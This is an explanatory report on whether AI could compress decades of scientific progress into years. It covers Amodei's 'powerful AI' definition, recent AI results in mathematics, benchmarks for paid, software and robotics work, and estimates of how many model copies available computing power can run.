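# Could AI do the work of many experts at once, and what would compressed progress mean for institutions?

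## What does the claim of compressed progress say?

Compressed progress is the idea that scientific and technical advances that would take decades at the past pace could arrive within a few years. Some AI developers and researchers expect this once AI systems match top experts in most fields and run in very large numbers. The best-known version is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei once worked in biology and neuroscience. He now runs Anthropic, which builds and sells the Claude models, so he has a financial stake in the kind of system he describes.

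Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and then write, calculate or operate software in response to instructions. Training one is slow and expensive, but running it afterwards is comparatively cheap, and a company can run many copies at once, each working on its own task. A human expert takes decades to educate and can't be copied, and much of the claim of compressed progress depends on this difference.

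Amodei's essay sketches how things might look if everything goes right, and he describes its contents as educated guesses. He sets aside whether and when the technology will arrive, and writes about the five to ten years after it does.

### Powerful AI

What has to arrive is something Amodei calls "powerful AI". He avoids the more common term AGI, for artificial general intelligence, because he finds it imprecise and laden with science fiction. His definition has six parts:

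1. In intelligence, by which he means a general ability to solve problems, the system beats a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
2. It has every channel open to a person who works remotely: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does so better than the most capable people in the world.
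3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, coming back with questions where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as colleagues do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

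Some of these parts are much harder to meet than others. The speed was not new even in 2024. Amodei noted that existing systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The second part is far harder than it looks, since a system would have to outperform the best people at almost anything a person can do through a screen. A system could meet some of the requirements years before it meets the rest, and people who disagree about whether powerful AI is close are often thinking of different requirements.

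In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated the definition almost word for word before turning from the benefits of such systems to their dangers. He also acknowledged that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

### Two slogans and what they cover

Amodei summed up the six parts as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (a building full of computers). The phrase caught on, and he has since used it as a warning too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that in January 2026 he described a country of 50 million Nobel-level minds that might pose the most serious national security threat in a century.

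Amodei predicts that AI would speed up progress in biology and medicine about tenfold, achieving in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". His list of possible results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, and doubling the human lifespan. He says he did not use a rigorous method to produce the list.

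The claim compares progress with AI to what people would have achieved without it, which nobody will ever observe. Amodei suggests extrapolating from what the 20th century achieved, or asking what would follow from ten more inventions on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Either approach gives a sense of the claim's size, but nobody could use it to determine, ten years on, whether the true multiple was six or fifteen.

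He gave the tenfold figure only for biology and medicine and, by the same reasoning, neuroscience. He was less confident about economic growth because people constrain economies in so many ways. The essay describes growth of 20% a year in the developing world only as a dream scenario that will not happen by default. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace or democracy.

Others have been less careful with the claim. The entry for *Machines of Loving Grace* in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography describes a century of "scientific and social progress" in the same 5 to 10 years, across five areas that include governance and human meaning. Amodei has also stated the claim more broadly. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he spoke of a century of scientific and medical progress in a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical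 Progress in 10?* (2026). "Scientific" includes physics, chemistry and many other fields for which the 2024 essay made no such case.

By then a great deal of money depended on the prediction. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth $1.75 trillion, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes the shareholder pressure the company now faces. Shortly before the share sale, Amodei had promised in a video for prospective investors that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In 2024 he had said he was reluctant to write about AI's benefits partly because he disliked "talking your book", traders' slang for praising what one owns.

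Amodei does say some things that don't sound like a sales pitch. In a September 2026 interview covered by CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the exponential growth of AI a warning sign and a reason to slow down. This is limited evidence of candour, since a warning about how powerful a product will become also advertises the product. His argument may still be right, but his confidence alone is little reason to believe it.

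### Returns to intelligence

The argument borrows from economics the idea of the marginal return to a factor of production, such as labour, land or capital. The marginal return is the extra output that comes from one more unit of a factor while everything else stays the same. Amodei's example is an air force with 100 planes and 100 pilots, one to a plane. Fifty more pilots would put hardly any more planes in the air. He wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon.

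Where intelligence is abundant, something else plays the part of the missing planes. Amodei names five candidates.

Cells divide and animals age at rates that no amount of thinking changes, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a large project may have a minimum duration. Missing data can also limit progress. Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their many ingenious theories, and a superintelligent physicist might have the same problem, at least until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Some systems are also intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power makes forecasts only slightly longer.

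People also impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites the rules for clinical trials, and says that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight even though both technologies worked. The last constraints are the laws of physics, which limit how fast a signal can travel, how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

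Of the five limits, only physical laws are absolute. An air force short of planes can fly the ones it has in shifts and later build more. Similarly, Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence at first, but expects AI to help overcome them later, through advances such as a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment or a better system of clinical trials. He thinks AI will probably be used to improve AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because an even smarter system would face the same five limits.

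Amodei uses this framework to reject two positions. The first is that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days by solving every scientific and practical problem. He objects that hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The opposite position is that data and social friction already limit progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He takes this position seriously and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising it, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster, especially if they could run experiments and direct human teams as well as analyse data.

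That answer rules out "very little", but it does not establish a tenfold increase. A doubling of the pace and a hundredfold increase both lie between the positions he rejects, and the five limits cannot narrow the range by themselves because he gives no magnitudes for them. The tenfold figure also depends on his judgement that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and that more talent would make them come much faster. Even with that judgement, he does not set a precise upper limit. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a century in one year, since too many slow experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. He guessed that some readers would find all this tame, and replied that the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

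### A century in a decade

Five months after Amodei's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research nonprofit Forethought published a separate argument for a similar pace of progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that advanced AI would more likely than not drive a century of technological progress in a decade, unless the world agrees to slow down.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from research effort, the amount of skilled thinking that people and machines put into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI's contribution grows many times faster, so once it rivals the human contribution, total research effort should rise sharply, and technology should advance rapidly with it. In Amodei's "country of geniuses", a million copies working at ten times human speed, the bottom of his range, would do as much thinking in a year as ten million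 people. That is roughly the number of researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse count in the world today.

People quote the two claims interchangeably, but one could be true and the other false. Amodei's claim of a compressed 21st century is about particular fields, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's is about technology on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large differences between fields, with mathematics and computer science advancing quickly while drug development and high-energy physics wait for experiments. By their measure, a century's worth of progress could arrive even if medicine did not advance at all, in which case Amodei's claim would be false. They also stress that human decision-making would not speed up along with the technology, so they see the pace as a problem to prepare for, whatever its benefits.

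### Four levels

So "ten times faster" is unclear until we say what is getting faster. Progress can speed up at four levels: AI capabilities, discoveries, the technology in use, and income growth. A gain at one level may not lead to a gain at the next.

Take a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. Suppose an AI system learns to design promising molecules in an afternoon, where a team of chemists used to need a year. That is a real leap at the level of what AI can do. Whether it yields a discovery depends on whether any of the molecules works, and to find out, someone has to grow cells, which can take weeks, and treat animals, which can take months or more. If the whole road from idea to pharmacy took ten years, and design took one of them, then instant design would still leave nine. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

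If the molecule works in animals, it is a discovery, but no patient has taken it yet. Trials in people often last years, a regulator has to approve the drug, a factory has to make it, and doctors and patients have to want it. Amodei said in November 2026 that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time. He does think medicine is a favourable case, because drugs that pass their trials generally get used, unlike nuclear reactors. Even so, he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

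Curing a disease may do little to raise measured income, because national accounts record what people produce and sell, and health affects them only indirectly. A cheap Alzheimer's pill that spared families years of nursing care could greatly improve their lives and still lower measured spending on care. Few patients would go back to work, since most have retired. Malaria, by contrast, strikes children and people of working age, and Amodei expects its eradication to transform productivity in the countries where it is common.

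Health can also improve without new discoveries. Many existing treatments have yet to reach everyone who needs them, and better logistics could save a great many lives.

Anthropic's spending reflects the gap between the top level and the bottom one. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei was confident of reaching the "country of geniuses" soon but much less sure when the revenue would follow. He said even a slight error in timing could ruin the company, so Anthropic was buying computing capacity more cautiously than its largest rivals.

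## How close are today's systems to expert work across most fields?

Amodei's definition of powerful AI begins with a single system that outperforms a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and nobody has a test for that. As of December 2026, there are only separate results from different fields and models, and they are hard to reconcile. AI has settled a mathematical question that had been open since 1859, but one of the strongest publicly available models fails more than half of the ordinary freelance projects it is given.

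### Mathematics

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to what Amodei described. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

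Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, but no conventional paper. Several independent checkers accepted the code within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines.

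Twelve days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic published an answer to the invariant subspace problem, using an argument found by an internal Claude model. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, which have a notion of length and angle and, in the case that matters here, infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude built an operator for which no such part exists. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators like this on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, but the Hilbert case had stayed open. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant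 subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three separate checkers.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about when quantum computers beat ordinary ones. The known dramatic speed-ups, such as Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers, mostly depend on a hidden pattern in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could have an exponential advantage on random inputs, which almost never have a pattern. They measured work by how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s.

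After a quantum computer looks at a string of bits T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in those bits, with degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial, with variance v and degree d, has at least one bit that changes its value, on average, by at least some fixed power of v/d when flipped, however long the string is. They also showed that if this is true, an ordinary computer could estimate the quantum computer's answer on nearly all strings after reading only a few bits. The quantum computer's advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs could then never be exponential.

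Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system, which had a complete proof on the third day. Four Stanford researchers who had settled a special case in August called it "a huge result". The proof was a gain in capability and discovery but produced no new technology. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was pleased but noted that the theorem rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts had not believed in and does not change how anyone builds a quantum computer.

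### Counting the successes and the failures

Companies announce what worked, so three famous theorems are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, partly avoids this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then counting how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

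Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, not how hard or important it is. The wave also includes results that people reached with heavy AI assistance, not only those that AI reached largely alone. Still, a different ranking seems unlikely to bring 32 in half a year down to anything like the old record.

Counterexamples, which a machine can search for by brute force, make up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of what people produced over the past decade. The invariant subspace result was a counterexample, but some of the others could not have come from a search through examples. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how quickly any method can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Half of that statement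 is a lower bound, which has to exclude every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been confident that the answer was 2.

Failure rates are harder to find, because few companies publish them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the figures for one large release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model, and on October 6 it published papers on 372 of them. It listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions come to about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

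A human mathematician who fully solved 6% of the major open problems she was given would be the greatest who ever lived. A system with the same record meets the definition by any standard people apply to one another, since the definition doesn't require it to solve everything.

The October results suggest that a single copy can settle a serious open problem in an afternoon, although the most famous results needed more than that. Leech and colleagues report that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. There was at least one exception. OpenAI's proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. That proof also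 involved a professional number theorist, and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from several instances working for days.

Mathematicians disagree about how original these solutions are. Roman Sauer, one of more than a hundred people whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called them "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues were less impressed by the 7/8 result, which, according to its own write-up, mainly makes two existing methods compatible. Both reactions may describe the same talent for noticing that a tool from one area of mathematics fits a problem in another. A model that has read nearly all of mathematics is well placed to do this, and much human mathematics works that way too.

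### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers work that is closer to ordinary employment than proving theorems. Researchers give an AI agent real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass, so work that falls just short counts as a failure.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), when the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, the best score listed in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest public model, was 41.3%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored about 21%. One release roughly doubled the best score in the comparison, which is a good reason not to rely on any claim about what AI can't do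 at work.

The standard behind the 41.3% is one competent freelancer, while Amodei's definition sets the bar at the best in the world. A freelancer could also finish all of these projects remotely, so they leave out work that has to be done in person. And a client who hires the model doesn't know in advance which two projects in five will turn out well, so somebody has to check them all.

Anthropic's figures for office work are similar. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. Anthropic reports two scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 leads when graders mark against a list of criteria, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Both scoring methods are reasonable, yet they put different models first, so small differences between models on such tests don't mean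 much.

AI's ability in professions such as finance, law and medicine is harder to judge. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can build financial reports that might take a week of effort, but it gives no score for them, and none of the 14 tests in its comparison is specifically about any of these fields.

### Software

Programming has more measurements than any other kind of work, and their results conflict. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades a code change by whether the program's maintainers would accept it. In Anthropic's comparison, the strongest model, Fable 5.2, scores 49.1%, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, and the best models from OpenAI and Google score in the low forties. By this measure, maintainers would send back about half of Fable 5.2's changes for more work.

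*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may come after human-level AI, mentions some impressive software work by AI. AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them.

The kind of job probably explains much of the difference. A translated program can be compared with the original, and any change in behaviour is a mistake. A security flaw is real if an attack works. A maintainer reviewing a change cares whether it runs, but also whether it is readable, fits the design and will cause trouble in a year, and no automatic test can check all of that.

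METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at 50% reliability completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.

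An eight-hour time horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, though the model may need only minutes. At that success rate, nobody could safely hand over tasks of that length. If a project had four such stages, each depending on the one before, and the model had an independent 50% chance at each, it would finish one project in 16. Employers usually want a success rate nearer 99%, and the horizon at that rate is much shorter.

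Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 "can run ambiguous engineering work for days" describes how long the model can keep working. In that time it could do what would take a person months, or it could make no progress. A long run counts towards Amodei's definition only if the finished work is correct. The Bun translation is good evidence that long runs can produce correct work, although that job had an unusually clear target.

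### Unfamiliar places and physical things

An expert can work out what is going on in an unfamiliar situation. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its test ARC-AGI-3 around that ability. The test puts an agent into small game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%.

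By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79% for Fable 5.2.

A company willing to tailor its software to a model will care about the adapted score. The standard setup is a fairer test of whether a model meets Amodei's definition, which describes something more like a new colleague who can work without special changes to the workplace. The model evidently had the ability to do the whole test but did not always use it.

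AI is further behind in physical work, but it is improving quickly there too. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the robots were simulated. A real workshop adds difficulties such as worn parts, bad light and misplaced objects.

Laboratory biology matters most for the compressed 21st century, and humans still run the experiments there. Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, summarises a case from September in which Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found a previously uncharacterised enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all of the biochemical work that followed, and they have not yet found out what the system does. Under the definition, a system must direct the experiments as well as suggest them. The search also used about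 950 agents, so it is not evidence of what a single copy can do.

Ordinary users may also see less than a model's full ability in biology. Anthropic's safeguards pass many biology questions from Fable 5.2 to a less capable model, because a strong model could help someone build a weapon. Researchers can apply for wider access.

### Does strength follow verifiability?

The usual explanation for this unevenness is that AI does best at verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results someone can check easily and reliably. One good reason to expect this is that developers train models partly by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to a correct answer, which works best when a machine can easily tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Easy checking also helps after training, because a model can discard its failed attempts before anyone sees them.

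One of OpenAI's October papers comes close to a natural experiment on how AI performs when a machine can check its work and when it can't. The paper proves the Unique Games conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, so a machine could check its logic, which was good. The explanation, which a machine couldn't check, was poor. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, had the first impression that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", as her husband reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026).

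That is only one paper and one irritated reader, but other evidence supports her view. Mowshowitz, who follows new models week by week and is often impressed by them, wrote in November that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. Amodei's definition includes writing extremely good novels, and there is no automatic way to check a novel's quality as Lean checks a mathematical proof.

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean either, though some biologists would like one. Torres describes a set of 12 "Millennium Problems for biology", chosen because a standard laboratory could check each answer within days to weeks, which is quick for biology. A model that learns by trial and error would be able to test many proofs in the time it took to get a result for one protein.

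Other results fit the explanation badly, because they show that a task can be easy to check and still hard for AI. Chart reading is easy to verify, since the right answer is on the page, yet Fable 5.2 scores only 73.4% on Chartography, a test of chart recognition, and its predecessor scored 44.8%. A program can check whether an agent has completed an ARC-AGI-3 environment, but in March the leading models could complete almost none. OpenAI's model did not fully solve roughly 94% of the company's 4,000 problems, and those were presumably about as easy to check as the ones it solved.

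AI also seems to be improving at work that people have to judge by eye. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people grade project by project, rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Perhaps skills that models learn on checkable tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over to other work, or perhaps developers have become better at training on human judgement. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If skills carry over, success in mathematics is an early sign of what will happen in other fields, but if they don't, mathematics could remain a special case for a long time. Aaronson, who thinks November looked much like the start of an AI singularity, hopes it will stay in "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

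An unreliable system's usefulness depends largely on how easily people can check its work. A 6% success rate is very useful in mathematics because failures waste little more than computing time and Lean can identify many of the successes. In freelance work, a person has to review everything even at a 41% success rate. The same model can therefore seem brilliant in one field and inexperienced and erratic in another, even if its underlying ability differs much less. Open-ended research should be among the hardest cases because nobody can say in advance what a good answer would look like.

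### The definition, part by part

Today's systems meet Amodei's definition in two respects. They read and write much faster than people do, and they can prove unsolved theorems. In mathematics, they arguably exceed what the definition requires.

Today's models meet several other requirements in part. They build and repair difficult software, but maintainers would reject about half of the best model's work on FrontierCode. They can use a computer much as a remote worker does, and Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests this ability. But doing the job better than anyone in the world takes much more than being able to use the tools. Models can work alone for days when the goal is clear. For loosely defined work, the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own description of its product, and none of these scores measures whether a model asks questions when a good employee would.

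AI still does not meet three requirements. It does not write extremely good novels. It has not shown that it can run a laboratory or handle robots at an expert's level outside a simulation. Nobody has shown that it outperforms the best people in most fields, because outside mathematics most of these tests compare a model with a competent professional or a fixed list of answers.

Amodei describes a single system that can do all of this, but the results so far come from several. An internal OpenAI model produced the October proofs, and non-public Anthropic models contributed to the Riemann, invariant subspace and Aaronson-Ambainis results. The scores for freelance work and robotics come from a model that anyone can pay to use. The private models may well be better at everything, but nobody outside the companies has seen a single model both prove a great theorem and finish a client's project.

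## Could one system do the work of many experts at once?

Besides ability, Amodei's definition requires that the computers used to train a model can run millions of copies of it. This requirement is easier to check than the others because it depends mostly on how much computing power a company has and how much each copy uses.

### Counting the copies

Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. To produce one token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter it uses, a parameter being one of the numbers that training adjusts. That gives a simple formula:

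copies = computing power available ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second at a human working pace)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, requires computers that perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the finished model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and works at 10 tokens a second, each copy uses 2 × 10¹² operations a second, and the same computers can run about 29 million copies. But chips usually do much less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. If running is a tenth as efficient, the number falls to about 3 million.

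Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or a little over eight a second.

Earlier estimates were much smaller. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, quotes an estimate of about 300,000 parallel copies of GPT-4, each writing ten words a second. Most of the difference is explained by computing power, since the example above has about 24 times as much as GPT-4's training run, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

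In autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. Even if the chips are idle most of the time, that is enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. GPT-5 probably needed between 1 and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on these figures with one based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is equivalent to about 26 million copies running day and night at human thinking speed, or 80 million workers on eight-hour shifts.

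### What brings the number down

The figure of 80 million workers assumes that a model gets as much done per token as a person does, but it usually gets less done. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At the rate Epoch AI uses for human thinking, a person gets through 30,000 tokens in that time. The model therefore needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens for the same result, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Today's models reach many of their best answers by first writing out long chains of reasoning, so a company that wants cleverer copies often has to run fewer of them.

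Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by a guess at how many operations a human brain performs, gives only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. These figures cover only tasks that AI can already do.

Memory is a separate constraint, and the formula leaves it out. Before a chip can calculate the next token, it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. It also needs a record of everything that copy has read and written so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses a simple rule for how long each step takes:

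time per step = the larger of (time to do the arithmetic, time to move the data)

Faster arithmetic doesn't help if moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Running many copies on the same chips reduces the data moved per copy, because the chips can fetch the parameters once for all of them. But each copy also keeps its own record of its task, which grows as the task goes on. A copy that has worked on a problem for three days takes up much more memory than one answering a quick question.

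*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), by aistack, a benchmarking project at the Belgian research centre imec, describes a small test of the large Chinese model Kimi K3. The model's parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, and it ran on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and 2.3 terabytes of memory. The server handled 16 coding sessions at once, which together produced 122 tokens a second, or just under eight each. That amounts to two copies per chip, each working at almost exactly human thinking speed. By the figures for OpenAI, each H100, an older chip, would run about 120 copies of the model in the worked example.

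Some of that gap comes from differences between the models. Much of the rest probably comes from scale, since a big company can spread one model over far more than eight chips and leave a larger share of the memory for the copies. Still, an estimate that counts only arithmetic operations could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory, the links between chips, and operations per second.

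Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a newer estimate for the whole industry based on high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many chips the memory shipments projected for 2025 to 2027 could supply, then multiplied by the number of sessions each chip can serve. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, they found that these chips could run between 33 and 171 million copies of the strongest models at once. Working nights and weekends, the copies would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

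Nobody will devote all those chips to research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Most of the models' output went to customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI hardware is not in the hands of the leading developers. It generates images and video, recommends products and does many other jobs.

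Price is also a limit. According to Li and Bye, if only a fifth of the projected capacity earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold annually, but even at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for roughly 4 to 8% of the capacity at those prices. Either prices will fall a long way or many of the copies will have no customers. Idle copies might help research, since a company could run them for little more than the cost of electricity, but investors would still have to pay for the chips.

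### Millions, or 50 million?

Amodei later imagined 50 million geniuses, many more than the "millions" of copies in his definition. They would take ten mental steps for every one of ours, which is the slow end of the definition's range of 10 to 100 times human speed.

The faster each copy runs, the fewer copies the same computers can run. A copy that runs ten times as fast uses ten times as many tokens a second, so the computers that could run 29 million copies at human speed could run 2.9 million at ten times that speed, or 290,000 at a hundred times. "Millions" is therefore about right for one large training cluster at the slow end of Amodei's range, ten times human speed, if running the model is as efficient as training it. At a tenth of that efficiency, the cluster could run only 290,000 copies at that speed.

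Fifty million copies at ten times human speed would need 10²¹ operations a second. That is 17 times what the cluster in the example provides, and more than 170 times if the models run inefficiently. The number falls within Li and Bye's range, but their range covers three years of chips for the entire industry, spread over many owners and buildings. Fifty million is much too high a forecast for a single datacentre in 2027 unless models come to need far less computation.

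Some forecasters expect one system to do the work of many experts at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That amounts to the thinking of 50 million people at normal speed. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains first, which are hard to predict.

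### Twenty-five times more every year

The claim of compressed progress depends more on how fast AI's total thinking capacity grows than on how many copies run in any one year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends to estimate that this capacity grows about 25-fold a year.

Two trends let companies run more copies of a model each year. One is efficiency. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens from GPT-3.5. Within three years, companies sold a better and faster model for about 4 cents, a 500th of the price. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly improvement at around tenfold. The other trend is growth in hardware, with the computing power available for running models increasing about 2.5-fold a year. If a company used both gains entirely to run more copies of a model that got no smarter, it could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as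 many after a year.

More recent data mostly support the two inputs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI has since reported a drop of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. On hardware, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Multiplying the lowest figures for the two inputs gives 13-fold growth a year, and multiplying the highest gives 60-fold.

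These products are somewhat too high. Tokens get cheaper partly because chips get better, and better chips also add to the measured growth in computing power, so the multiplication counts that improvement twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that chip performance per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year. Dividing their 25 by 1.35 to remove the double counting gives between 18 and 19.

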